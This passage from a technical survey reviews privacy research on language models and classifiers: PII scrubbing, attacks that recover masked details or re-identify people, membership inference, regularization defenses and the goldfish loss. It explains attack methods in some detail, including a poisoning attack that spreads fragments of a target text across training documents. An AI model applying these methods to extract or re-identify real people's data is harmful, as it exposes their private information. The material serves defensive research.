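If a developer trains a model on the original text and scrubs only the published copy of the dataset, an attacker can use the model and the scrubbed copy to try to recover what was removed. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R.R.*, asked models to repeat a masked passage with the gaps filled in, then ranked the answers partly by how much more likely they were under the fine-tuned model than under the public model it came from. With Llama 3.1 8B, the top answer was right for 26% of the masked items in court cases and 33% in corporate emails. They conclude that scrubbed training data is not safe, but they trained these models on unscrubbed text, so their results are evidence against scrubbing only the published copy and don't show how well scrubbing works before training.

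Furukawa and Oprea's study allows a cleaner measurement because the personal details in its conversations are invented, so no model could have been trained on them before. The researchers extended medical and legal questions from Reddit into longer chats in which the user asks for help with a task that involves PII, such as writing to a doctor. They fine-tuned models on these chats and then tried to recover particular users' details.

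Their attack has to deal with the fact that a model will suggest a common answer, such as a large city, for almost anyone. It therefore scores each candidate C by comparing two prompts:

score(C) = log P(C | prompt about the target) − log P(C | generic prompt)

For a birth date, the generic prompt might be "The date of birth is". A candidate scores well only if information about the target makes it more likely. The attack also keeps many unfinished candidates, because the start of the right answer can score poorly. For example, "12/1" might score higher than "12/3" even though "12/31" scores higher than "12/11".

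An attacker who knew only a user's name and made 50 guesses found the right email address in the medical data 15.9% of the time, compared with 7.9% for the same model before fine-tuning. The attacker found the right city 15.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% before fine-tuning. With a redacted copy of the conversation, the rate for cities rose to 22.6%, compared with 8.0% before fine-tuning. The attacker recovered birth dates less than 3% of the time, even with the redacted copy.

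Larger models leaked more. When an attacker had five guesses and a summary of the user's symptoms, fine-tuning did not raise the success rate for email addresses in a 3-billion-parameter model, but raised it by 4.8 percentage points in a 7-billion-parameter model and 13.8 points in a 14-billion-parameter one. Furukawa and Oprea also trained models on scrubbed conversations, but they measured only how useful these models were and report no attacks on them.

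### Identifying people from what remains

Even if a scrubber removed every name and date, the remaining text could help an attacker infer them. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, tested an attack on 127 court cases in which people had masked the PII by hand, so tagger errors did not affect the results. The attack retrieved related documents and used a 4-billion-parameter language model to fill each gap. It recovered the exact masked text for about 15% of the gaps when it could search court summaries, legal reports and similar material, and for 57% when it could also search the original judgments.

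The difference was largest for names and other direct identifiers, at about 7% versus 82%. The 57% figure is a worst case, since an attacker who already has the original judgments has little left to discover. Even the 15% figure is for a well-informed attacker, because the background material included articles by another language model summarizing the original cases.

An attacker may be able to identify a person from the text that remains after scrubbing, without recovering the removed details. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) gave a language model internet access and had it identify users of the forum Hacker News from their pseudonymous profiles. The model also identified participants in anonymized interviews about their use of AI. This work would take a human investigator hours.

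Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, measured how much a scrubber helps against AI agents that try to identify people from text. They generated 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people, removed all personal names, and asked agents to work out who each interview was about. Running the scrubber Presidio on 143 of the interviews lowered the agents' average success rate only from 75.1% to 62.0%, and the best agent still identified 85.3% of the people. Presidio changed just 0.42% of the characters. Most of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases, such as a job description alongside a project and a period of time.

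The 85.3% figure doesn't apply to people in general. Wen and Li chose only interviews that at least one agent had identified before masking, and everyone in them had talked about themselves publicly on Reddit. These limits are less likely to explain the small effect of scrubbing, because it comes from comparing the same interviews before and after masking.

Wen and Li got better results by targeting the phrases that attackers use. They trained a small language model on records of earlier attacks to find these phrases. Deleting them removed 2.64% of the text and lowered the average attack success rate to 35.1%. Replacing personal details with plausible false ones lowered it to 34.2%, although some agents dismissed the resulting contradictions as transcription errors. Both methods remove or falsify information that may be useful.

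Attacks that re-identify people from scrubbed text need the text itself, so someone who can see only a model trained on it must first get the model to output a revealing passage. For example, if the model has memorized a line about the midwife on Fenn Island, masking her name in the training data will not stop someone who extracts that line from identifying her by her job and location.

### How removing one person's data can expose another's

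Models don't memorize each person's details independently. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues inserted real email addresses into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result (*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, 2025). They gave the model 25,000 short prompts from the web and counted the addresses in its output.

The researchers first removed every address that the model had output and fine-tuned the original GPT-2 XL again on the remaining data. The new model output addresses that the previous one had not. The researchers repeated this until the same prompts produced no more addresses, which took four rounds. Removing a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones.

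Training involves some randomness, so a new model might reveal different addresses even if the data stayed the same. To check this, the researchers retrained five models without removing anything. Compared with these five, the models trained after a removal revealed more addresses that the original model had not. These addresses already had low perplexity under the original model, which suggests that it had almost memorized them.

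Adding addresses to the training data also made other people's addresses easier to extract. When the researchers doubled the number of addresses in the data, the number they could extract rose from 57 to 283. In one group of addresses that had been in the data all along, the number extracted rose more than sevenfold as the researchers added other people's addresses.

Both adding and removing addresses exposed other people's addresses, but having fewer in the data reduced the total leakage. This is a reason to scrub as many as possible. Removing some addresses also changed which of the others leaked, so a developer who deletes one customer's details on request should test the retrained model for other customers' details as well.

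Later training can also make a model reveal details that it did not reveal at first. Borkar and colleagues found 177 addresses that became extractable only after the model had trained on further text. When they removed the later passages containing the same names and repeated that stage of training, all but 10 of these addresses stopped leaking. If a scrubber masks addresses but not names, a person's name left in other documents could therefore make an address the scrubber missed easier to extract.

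### What scrubbing costs

Scrubbing takes little computing time. Li and colleagues measured 0.04 seconds per sample on a dataset of corporate emails, compared with 0.59 seconds for training. Scrubbing's main drawback is that it makes the model less useful, but how much less varies greatly between studies.

| Study and data | Perplexity without scrubbing | Perplexity with scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
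| Lukas and colleagues, court cases | 9 | 16 |
| Li and colleagues, court cases | 7.53 | 14.01 |
| Furukawa and Oprea, medical conversations | 2.37 | 2.47 |
| Furukawa and Oprea, legal conversations | 2.25 | 2.37 |

Court cases are full of names, dates and places, which probably explains much of the difference. When Lukas and colleagues masked the PII in the undefended model's output, its perplexity rose from 9 to 14. This suggests that most of the damage from scrubbing came from the missing PII, and only a small part from the model getting worse at predicting other words. On these cases, DP-SGD did less damage than scrubbing in both studies. The gap was small for Lukas and colleagues, who measured a perplexity of 14 with DP-SGD and 16 with scrubbing, but Li and colleagues measured only 8.02 with DP-SGD.

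Perplexity can also hide failures that users would notice immediately. Furukawa and Oprea gave their models tasks that require personal information, such as editing an email that contains the user's birth date. The models trained on scrubbed text had learned to write masks in place of such details, and often did so even when the user had supplied them. Only 64.3% of their answers to medical tasks and 84.8% of their answers to legal tasks were free of masks, compared with 100% for models trained on the original text.

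Replacing PII with realistic false details should prevent this failure, because the training data would contain no masks. Furukawa and Oprea didn't test this, and it could teach the model false facts. An invented phone number does little harm in an example email, but a false date or place in a court judgment could make the model wrong about the case.

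## Regularization and early stopping in classifiers

Scrubbing does little against membership inference, because a model can still memorize whatever remains of each record. Regularization is any change to training that keeps a model from fitting its training records too closely, usually so that it does better on new ones. Membership inference relies on the model having lower loss on members than on non-members, so a method that narrows this difference should make members harder to identify. Many developers already use regularization, which makes it an easy defense to adopt.

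### Why a small gap can hide exposed records

The usual sign of overfitting is a gap between training and test accuracy. Because that gap is an average, a few badly exposed records barely change it. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 records, 50 of which are so odd that the model classifies them correctly only if it has trained on them. Its predictions on the other 9,950 are the same whether or not it has trained on them. The gap is then only half a percentage point, but the predicted label alone reveals whether each of those 50 records was in the training set.

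Aerni and colleagues measured how uneven exposure is by running LiRA against almost 20,000 CIFAR-10 models and calculating a separate TPR for each image. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA identified about 4% of members overall, but it identified the most exposed image in 99.9% of the models trained on it. The most exposed images showed, among other things, people labeled "truck", a bird on a car, and an airplane without wings.

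Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence. A model that gives the right label a probability of 80% for one record and 99.99% for another is correct on both, but the second record is much more likely to be a member. Jebreel and colleagues therefore measured the ratio of average test loss to average training loss. One of their CIFAR-10 classifiers was 99.9% accurate on its training images and 93.6% accurate on new ones, a gap of about 6 percentage points, but its test loss was 71 times its training loss. With more regularization, the gap narrowed only to about 5 points, while the ratio fell to 1.9 and LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell from 10.3% to 2.7%.

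They recommend the loss ratio as a warning sign that a developer can check without running an attack. It is only a rough guide, since one of their classifiers for shopping records had a lower ratio (1.7) than the regularized CIFAR-10 model but a higher TPR (4.5%). The ratio also compares two averages, so it too can miss a few exposed records.

### What each method does to the losses

Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights to the loss that training minimizes:

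total loss = prediction loss + (λ/2) · ‖w‖²

Here w is the vector of the model's weights and λ sets the penalty's strength. A classifier usually needs large weights to put almost all its probability on one label. The penalty therefore keeps members' losses from falling to nearly zero, which brings them closer to non-members' losses. If the penalty also pushes the model toward more general patterns, non-members' losses fall.

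Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. The model then can't depend on a few particular units to recognize a single record, which makes that record's loss harder to reduce.

Data augmentation trains the model on altered copies of each record, such as flipped, cropped or rotated images. The model sees the exact original less often, so it has less opportunity to fit its details. *Modeling Neural Networks with Privacy Using Neural Stochastic Differential Equations* (2025) describes, among other defenses, a stronger variant called mixup, which blends two records and their labels into one training example.

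Early stopping ends training after fewer passes over the data. Late in training, loss on members keeps falling while loss on non-members levels off or rises, so stopping sooner leaves the two loss distributions closer together.

Label smoothing changes the labels instead. In a ten-class problem, the target probabilities might be 91% for the right class and 1% for each of the others. This keeps members' losses from reaching zero, so it seems that it should protect them.

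Khalil and colleagues compared these methods, apart from augmentation, on shopping records (Purchase100) and on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Purchase100 test accuracy | Purchase100 attack AUC | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 87.5% | 0.57 | 87.9% | 0.60 |
| Early stopping | 89.6% | 0.55 | 87.9% | 0.60 |
| Weight decay, λ = 0.0005 | 89.3% | 0.53 | 91.5% | 0.57 |
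| Weight decay, λ = 0.001 | 88.4% | 0.52 | 89.6% | 0.58 |
| Weight decay, λ = 0.005 | 76.2% | 0.51 | 59.7% | 0.50 |
| Weight decay (λ = 0.0005) and 25% dropout | 87.1% | 0.52 | 91.8% | 0.56 |
| Weight decay (λ = 0.0005) and 50% dropout | 84.5% | 0.51 | 84.9% | 0.54 |
| Label smoothing | 88.5% | 0.59 | 86.5% | 0.67 |
| DP-SGD (ε = 2.38 and 4.95) | 61.2% | 0.50 | 59.6% | 0.50 |

On CIFAR-10, mild weight decay with a little dropout worked best, raising accuracy by about 4 percentage points while still reducing leakage. The strongest weight decay reduced the attack to random guessing but also lowered accuracy to about 60%. DP-SGD had the same accuracy and attack AUC, and it also provides a formal privacy guarantee. Early stopping cut training time on Purchase100 from 20 minutes to just over 3. It did not improve privacy on CIFAR-10, because the model had already reached 99.97% training accuracy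 when training stopped.

These results understate the risk to outliers because the attacks compared each record's loss or prediction uncertainty with the same threshold, and because AUC is an average.

### Combining methods, tested with LiRA

Jebreel and colleagues tested combinations of these methods with LiRA, using 256 shadow models. Their baseline image classifiers already had weight decay and basic augmentation. In the stronger setting, they doubled the weight decay and added 10% dropout, rotation, color changes and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another. For shopping records, they doubled the weight decay and added 50% dropout. In a third setting, they took a model trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, and fine-tuned it briefly with similar regularization.

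| Dataset | Baseline: accuracy, TPR | Stronger regularization: accuracy, TPR | With pretraining: accuracy, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6%, 10.3% | 94.1%, 2.7% | 97.0%, 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.3%, 15.8% | 68.2%, 3.1% | 83.6%, 2.4% |
| Purchase100 | 94.9%, 4.5% | 93.2%, 0.8% | Not tested |
| Traffic signs | 98.7%, 0.3% | Not tested | 98.9%, 0.1% |

Stronger regularization reduced the TPRs, measured at an FPR of 0.1%, by a factor of about four to five and changed accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. Pretraining helped further, but these figures cover only the fine-tuning data and don't measure what the model reveals about ImageNet.

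*Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports an even larger effect, with modern augmentation making attacks up to 100 times less effective. Knowing how the target was trained did not help the attacker in those experiments, which the study attributes partly to the randomness that such methods add to training. That reduction is a best case, and the results of Jebreel and colleagues suggest that developers should usually expect less.

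### The cost of strong weight decay

The gains in accuracy come from mild regularization. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes*, Thaker, Kale and colleagues (2026) used much stronger weight decay. They studied an attacker who has no examples of the class under attack, such as an auditor who wants to know whether a model was trained on illegal images but can't legally collect any. LiRA works badly here because its shadow models never learn the missing class. Thaker and colleagues instead trained a model to predict, for each image, the score that only 1% of non-members would exceed, and their attack flags any image that scores higher.

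| Weight decay | Test accuracy on CIFAR-100 | TPR at 1% FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 76% | 4.6% | 0.71 |
| 0.005 | 65% | 2.5% | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 1.3% | 0.52 |

An attacker who guessed at random would have a TPR of 1%, so the strongest penalty removed nearly all the measured leakage, but it lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points. The mildest setting was already a common one, so accuracy could not easily be improved. An attacker with examples of the target class would probably have found more leakage at every penalty strength.

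### When a regularizer increases leakage

Label smoothing made membership inference easier in both of Khalil and colleagues' tests. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's advantage rose from 22 percentage points to 37. They suggest that label smoothing leaves a recognizable pattern in the model's predictions on training records. Training might, for example, pull every member's score toward the same target, such as a probability of 91%, while non-members' scores remain scattered. On Purchase100, label smoothing raised both test accuracy and leakage, so a developer can't assume that improving accuracy also improves privacy.

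The evidence on weight decay is mixed. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) cites earlier work in which weight decay made image classifiers more vulnerable. In its own experiments on language models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, weight decay penalties between 0.0001 and 0.1 changed the best attack's AUC by less than 0.01. These penalties also barely affected the model's performance, so they may have been too weak to matter.

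*ImpMIA* (2025) introduces an attack based on a theory of how training shapes a model's weights. Against CIFAR-10 models, the attack had an AUC of 0.81 both with and without weight decay of 0.0001. At an FPR of 0.01%, its TPR was 2.9% without weight decay and 2.8% with it. Mild weight decay on its own may therefore do almost nothing against a strong attack.

### Training against a simulated attacker

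Weight decay and dropout reduce leakage only as a side effect. In 2018, Milad Nasr, Reza Shokri and Amir Houmansadr proposed adversarial regularization, which makes resistance to membership inference part of the training objective. The developer trains the classifier F alongside a simulated attacker I, a second neural network. The attacker receives the classifier's prediction for a record and the record's true label, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Anything above 0.5 means "member". The objective has a min-max form:

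min over F of [ L(F) + λ · max over I of G(F, I) ]

L is the classifier's ordinary loss, G is the attacker's success, and λ sets how much weight privacy gets. Each training step has two parts.

1. The attacker learns to tell training records from a separate set of validation records. It maximizes

   G = ½ · (average of log I over training records) + ½ · (average of log(1 − I) over validation records)

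2. The classifier then learns to predict well while misleading the attacker. It minimizes the average over training records of

   prediction loss + λ · log I

Suppose the attacker's output I for a training record is 0.9. If the classifier's prediction changes so that I falls to 0.5, log I falls from −0.11 to −0.69, which lowers the classifier's objective by 0.59λ. Training will make that change unless it raises the prediction loss by more than 0.59λ.

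Nasr and colleagues reported that attacks on the defended models were right 51.6% of the time on Purchase100 and 51.0% on Texas100, a set of hospital discharge records. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on either dataset. They measured attack accuracy with a neural-network attacker much like the one used in training. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, retested the defense with simpler attacks that compute one number from the model's prediction and compare it with a threshold. For example, an attacker can use the probability of the correct label, with a different threshold for each class. The thresholds come from a shadow model trained with the same defense.

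Another of their attacks uses a modified form of entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is. Ordinary entropy is low whenever a model is confident, even if it is confidently wrong. The modified version takes the true label y into account:

modified entropy = −(1 − p_y) · log p_y − Σ_{i≠y} p_i · log(1 − p_i)

In a two-class problem, a prediction that gives one label a probability of 99% has an ordinary entropy of 0.06 whether or not that label is right. Its modified entropy is 0.0002 if the label is right and 9.1 if it is wrong, so an attacker can treat low values as a sign of membership without mistaking confident errors for members.

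Adversarial regularization lowers test accuracy, so Song and Mittal also tested whether simply stopping training early could give the same protection. They trained an ordinary model, saved it after every pass over the data, and picked a saved version about as accurate as the defended model.

| Dataset and training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy of original neural attack | Accuracy of best simple attack |
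|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100, no defense | 99.8% | 80.9% | 67.6% | 67.1% |
| Purchase100, adversarial regularization | 92.7% | 76.6% | 51.6% | 59.5% |
| Purchase100, early stopping | 92.9% | 76.4% | Not reported | 59.2% |
| Texas100, no defense | 81.0% | 52.3% | 63.0% | 67.8% |
| Texas100, adversarial regularization | 56.6% | 46.4% | 51.0% | 58.6% |
| Texas100, early stopping | 59.3% | 47.9% | Not reported | 59.5% |

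Adversarial regularization reduced leakage, but early stopping reduced it about as much at about the same accuracy. On Texas100, the early-stopped model was slightly more accurate and leaked slightly more. Early stopping needs no second network or extra tuning, and takes less computing time than full training.

The accuracy figures alone show that the original evaluation underestimated membership leakage. Yeom and colleagues' simple attack calls every correctly classified record a member. With equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is 50% plus half the gap between the classifier's training and test accuracy. The defended Purchase100 model had a gap of 16.1 percentage points, so this attack is right 58% of the time, compared with the reported 51.6%. The defense worked against one kind of attack, but the classifier was still overfitting.

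Song and Mittal recommend that researchers compare any defense that lowers accuracy with early stopping at the same accuracy. They also found that models defended by MemGuard, which adds noise to confidence scores, leak much more than MemGuard's developers had reported. Their main measure, attack accuracy, is an average, so their tests don't show whether adversarial regularization protects the most exposed records better than early stopping does.

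### RelaxLoss and mislabeled images

RelaxLoss, which Dingfan Chen, Ning Yu and Mario Fritz proposed in 2022, stops the training loss from falling below a chosen target τ.

1. Compute the average loss of the batch.
2. If it is above τ, take an ordinary gradient descent step, which lowers the loss.
3. If it is at or below τ, take a modified gradient ascent step, which raises the loss.

The training loss therefore settles near τ instead of approaching zero. The closer τ is to the loss on new records, the less the average loss should differ between members and non-members.

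Aerni and colleagues tested RelaxLoss on CIFAR-10 with LiRA, first on ordinary images and then on 500 canaries with random wrong labels. They set the target loss to about 0.59, the highest value that kept test accuracy at or above 88%. That loss corresponds to a probability of about 55% for the correct label, so the defense made the model much less confident.

| Measure | No special defense | RelaxLoss |
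|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 94.5% | 88.9% |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR, ordinary images | 13.4% | 2.2% |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR, mislabeled images | 100% | 74.1% |

RelaxLoss reduced the attack's true-positive rate (TPR) on ordinary images to a sixth of its original value, but the attack still identified nearly three-quarters of the mislabeled images as training data. Real datasets contain labeling errors and other outliers, so the people those records describe could still be at high risk even when the average TPR is low.

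A likely reason is that the target applies only to the average loss of a batch. Suppose a picture of a frog is labeled "truck", and a model gives that label a probability of 0.1% if it hasn't trained on the picture and 30% if it has. Training then lowers the loss on the picture from 6.9 to 1.2. This is still above the target of 0.59, but the other images can keep the batch average near the target. LiRA compares the picture's score with typical scores for that same picture, so it easily detects a change this large.

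Aerni and colleagues also regularized their model without a special defense. They trained it with weight decay of 0.0005 and with flipped and shifted copies of the images, but LiRA still identified every mislabeled image. Common levels of regularization can therefore leave the most unusual records completely exposed. The stronger combination that Jebreel and colleagues tested might protect them better, but the averages in their main results aren't enough to tell.

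### Defenses from 2025 and 2026

Some newer defenses target particular attacks. Sharma, Fok and Thing (2026), in *TIER*, address models that explain their predictions by showing which pixels mattered most. An attacker can mask those pixels step by step and record how the model's confidence falls. It tends to fall faster for members, because the model relies on details it has memorized. TIER imitates this attack during training and adds two penalties to the ordinary loss:

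total loss = prediction loss + λ · (L_KL + β · L_var)

To compute the penalties L_KL and L_var, the training program masks the 5%, 10% and 20% of pixels that most affect the prediction. L_KL measures how much the model's predictions change, and L_var measures how much the loss of confidence varies between images in the same batch. The weights λ and β control the strength of the penalties. The full method also uses flipped, rotated and cropped images.

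Sharma and colleagues tested TIER against attacks guided by seven explanation methods. On traffic signs, the attacks' TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell from 12–37% to at most 0.15%, while test accuracy fell from 75% to 74%. On CIFAR-10, attack accuracy fell from 62–66% to 53–56%, and test accuracy from 84% to 77%. On CIFAR-100, attack accuracy fell from 79–87% to 58–60%, and test accuracy from 48% to 42%.

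The CIFAR-100 result has the same problem as the original tests of adversarial regularization. The defended model was 74% accurate on its training images and 42% accurate on new ones, a gap of 32 percentage points. TIER weakened the explanation-guided attacks, but an attacker who ignored the explanations and called every correctly classified image a member would be right about 66% of the time, more often than any of them. Sharma and colleagues compared TIER with DP-SGD, MemGuard and an undefended model. Because TIER greatly reduced training accuracy, a comparison with early stopping would help show how much of the benefit comes from its penalties.

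Khalil and colleagues propose protecting outliers after training by blending the model's raw scores for each record with the typical scores of the predicted class. The blending changes the scores of outliers most. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the attacker's advantage from 22 to 12 percentage points in an undefended model, and from 15 to 8 points in the model with weight decay and 25% dropout. Test accuracy did not change. They tested the method only against attacks that use the altered scores, and a label-only attack could avoid the defense wherever the predicted label stays the same.

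They also suggest finding the exposed records, removing them and retraining, but the list of exposed records changes from one training run to the next. Jebreel and colleagues trained sets of shadow models 12 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. At a target FPR of 0.001%, LiRA flagged 4,833 images in at least one run but only 367 in all 12. Ranking the images by exposure was more reliable, and any two runs shared an average of 4,157 of their 5,000 highest-ranked images. A developer would therefore do better to protect a large group than to remove the few images that one attack flags. Removal could also expose other records, as Borkar and colleagues found when they removed email addresses from a language model's training data.

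## Training language models to memorize less text

Weight decay and dropout can make a classifier leak less, but they don't stop a language model from memorizing text. So developers have tried changing what the model learns from each passage. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen et al., 2024) introduced the goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training objective. Other methods confine memorized text to parts of the network that the developer deletes after training, or search a finished model for the parts that hold memorized text.

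### From the ordinary loss to the goldfish loss

A language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. For a training passage of L tokens, the ordinary next-token loss is

loss = −(1/L) · Σ log P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

Here P is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, x_i. The loss approaches zero as all these probabilities approach 1, so a model can lower the loss by memorizing the passage.

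The goldfish loss counts only some of the tokens:

loss = −(1/|G|) · Σ G_i · log P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

G_i is 0 for about one token in k and 1 for the rest, and |G| is the number of tokens where G_i is 1. The model still receives the omitted tokens as context for predicting later ones, but it is never trained to produce them. When it reaches an omitted token while generating text, it has to predict the token from general patterns of language. If the prediction is wrong, the model continues from text that no longer matches the original.

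Suppose a model has perfectly memorized every token it was trained to predict in a 200-token passage, and predicts each omitted token correctly with probability 0.7. With k = 4, 50 tokens are omitted, and the chance of reproducing the passage exactly is 0.7⁵⁰, or about 2 in 100 million. With k = 50, only 4 are omitted, and the chance is 0.7⁴, or 24%.

### Omitting the same tokens from every copy

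The omitted tokens have to be the same in every copy of a passage. If the training program picked them at random each time, with k = 4, the chance of omitting a given token from all ten copies of a passage would be (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million, so the model would learn practically the whole passage. Omitting every fourth token also fails, because the passage can start at a different position in each document.

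Hans and colleagues instead let the preceding text decide. For each token, the training program does the following.

1. It takes the h tokens that come just before.
2. It feeds them to a hash function, which turns them into an effectively random number between 0 and 1. The same h tokens always give the same number.
3. If the number is below 1/k, it leaves the token out of the loss.

If two websites publish the same article under different headlines, the program omits the same tokens from both copies after the first h tokens of shared text.

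A short window can keep the model from learning common phrases. With h = 7, for example, it might never learn the last word of "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power". Hans and colleagues chose h = 13 because runs of 13 tokens rarely recur except in copied text. A longer window lets the model learn more of these phrases but makes the method more sensitive to edits, since changing one token changes the hash for the next h tokens.

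### What the founding experiments found

Hans and colleagues tried to force memorization by training a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. Given the beginning of each article, the model reproduced 84 of them exactly after training with the ordinary loss and none after training with the goldfish loss at k = 4.

They also trained 1.1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. To catch inexact copies, they measured Rouge-L. This score is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the original. An exact copy scores 1. At k = 3 and k = 4, scores were mostly in the same range as for a model that had never seen the passages.

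Models trained this way can still paraphrase their training text. In the 100-article test, the goldfish model's output overlapped with the original text about twice as much as the output of a model that had not trained on the articles. On BERTScore, which compares meaning, the goldfish model scored 75%, compared with 97% for the ordinary model and 5% for the one that had not trained on the articles. If the text contains someone's diagnosis, a paraphrase could do as much harm as an exact copy.

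The main drawback is that the model learns from fewer of the tokens it processes. At k = 4, it has to process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion, a third more. At k = 50, it has to process only 2% more. When Hans and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same number of tokens to learn from, their loss on new text was nearly identical. Benchmark scores showed no consistent difference even without this adjustment.

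*A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) retested the released models and found that those with a smaller k memorized less but predicted text slightly worse. It also describes a method that needs no retraining and reduced memorization about as much as k = 3, with better text prediction.

### Omitting 2% of tokens at larger scale

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, looked for a setting that drops fewer tokens from the training loss and chose k = 50, with a hash window of 50 tokens. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, of which 98% were educational web pages and 2% were public-domain books. The book passages were divided into groups of 500, and each group appeared a different number of times, from 1 to 128. The researchers gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and used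 Rouge-L to compare the next 500 tokens it generated with the original. Unrelated texts score about 0.18 on this measure because they share common words.

After 128 exposures, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with the ordinary loss scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4. The goldfish scores still rose slightly at the highest repetition counts, most visibly in the largest model.

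The effect on usefulness was small. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on two sets of science questions.

| Parameters | Loss | Perplexity | Harder questions | Easier questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Ordinary | 18.71 | 33.4% | 68.1% |
| 1 billion | Goldfish | 18.96 | 32.1% | 67.7% |
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 15.42 | 38.4% | 73.7% |
| 3 billion | Goldfish | 15.01 | 36.5% | 71.8% |
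| 8 billion | Ordinary | 13.15 | 42.2% | 76.0% |
| 8 billion | Goldfish | 12.44 | 43.0% | 76.9% |

The largest goldfish model did slightly better than its counterpart on nearly every test. But with only one pair of models per size, such small differences could come from random variation between training runs.

Swiss universities and research centers then used the same settings to train Apertus, a family of openly released language models. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, describe versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, both trained on 15 trillion tokens. They planted book passages in the training data up to 128 times and prompted the models with 50 to 5,000 tokens of each. Average Rouge-L stayed at about 0.18, the score for unrelated texts.

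This low score could have been misleading, because the models often fell into repetitive loops under greedy decoding, and a loop doesn't resemble the original text even if the model has memorized that text. Hernández-Cano and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random sampling. The output was then about as varied as the real books, and Rouge-L was still about 0.18.

### Why a larger k still worked

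The 24% chance of an exact copy at k = 50 in the example above seems inconsistent with these results. Passage length explains part of the difference. A 500-token passage has about 10 omitted tokens, so the chance of copying all of it is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. The model may also guess omitted tokens less accurately than the example assumes. If it guessed each one correctly only half the time, the chance would be 0.1%.

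A wrong guess changes the text that the model continues from, so the model often stops copying the original. Otherwise, Rouge-L would stay high despite a few wrong guesses. If every wrong guess ended the copying, a model with k = 50 that guessed right 70% of the time would copy an average of about 160 of the 500 tokens. That is roughly consistent with the scores below 0.4 in the controlled tests.

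It doesn't explain the even lower scores of Apertus, whose longest matching run averaged just over 1% of the passage. Dilution may have lowered them, since 128 copies are a far smaller share of 15 trillion tokens than of 83 billion. The developers did not train an Apertus model with the ordinary loss for comparison, so the controlled tests are better evidence of the goldfish loss's effect.

The original experiments also suggest that omitted tokens only partly explain why the model's output diverges from the training text. At k = 128, 1,937 of the 2,000 repeated passages diverged from the original, but only 41% of them did so at an omitted token. The rest diverged at a token the model had been trained to predict. A model of that size may not have memorized such long passages perfectly.

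These methods don't help much with short secrets. At k = 50, a 10-token phone number has an 82% chance of containing no omitted token, compared with 6% at k = 4. The Apertus developers used the goldfish loss mainly to prevent copying of copyrighted text, and filtered personal information out of the data separately.

### Near-copies with different omissions

Of 10,672 book passages in the Apertus tests, 22 had a Rouge-L of at least 0.7. All were from famous works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution, which also appear on many websites. The planted books had a line break about every 21 tokens, while web versions have them in different places. Nearly every 50-token hash window contains at least one line break, so training omits different tokens from each version, and the model can learn the tokens omitted from one version from the other.

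This weakness matters because large datasets contain many near-copies, as Shilov and colleagues found. A single edit changes which of the next 50 tokens are omitted. On average, one of those tokens was omitted before the edit, and there is a 98% chance that the model trains on it in the edited copy. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) studies a similar situation by fine-tuning models on versions of a text in which random tokens replace some of the real ones. No version shares a long run of tokens with the original, but together the versions can supply the tokens missing from each one.

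An attacker who can add documents to the training data can exploit the same weakness. *PoisonedParrot* (2025) describes an attack that spreads short fragments of a target text across many documents. If the fragments are shorter than the hash window, the window always includes some of the surrounding text, so the omitted tokens vary from document to document. With a window of h = 13 tokens, the poisoned model still generated text much closer to the target than an unpoisoned one did. Shortening the window to three tokens weakened the attack only slightly, and would keep the model from learning many ordinary phrases.

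### Beam search and membership inference

An attacker can also try several guesses for each omitted token. Hans and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps many possible continuations and looks for the one with the highest overall probability. A correct guess probably stands out because it makes the memorized tokens after it very likely. With 30 continuations, the attack still mostly failed at k = 3, but its advantage over greedy decoding grew as k increased.

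Beam search should therefore be a greater threat at k = 50. Xu and colleagues measured memorization only with greedy decoding, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues reported results for greedy decoding and random sampling. Their low scores are good evidence about ordinary use but much weaker evidence about an attacker who can see the model's probabilities and already has part of the text.

The goldfish loss offers little protection against membership inference, since the model still learns from most of each passage. Hans and colleagues tried to distinguish the 2,000 repeated Wikipedia passages from 2,000 that were not in the training data, first using the model's loss alone and then the compression score, which also accounts for how compressible the passage is.

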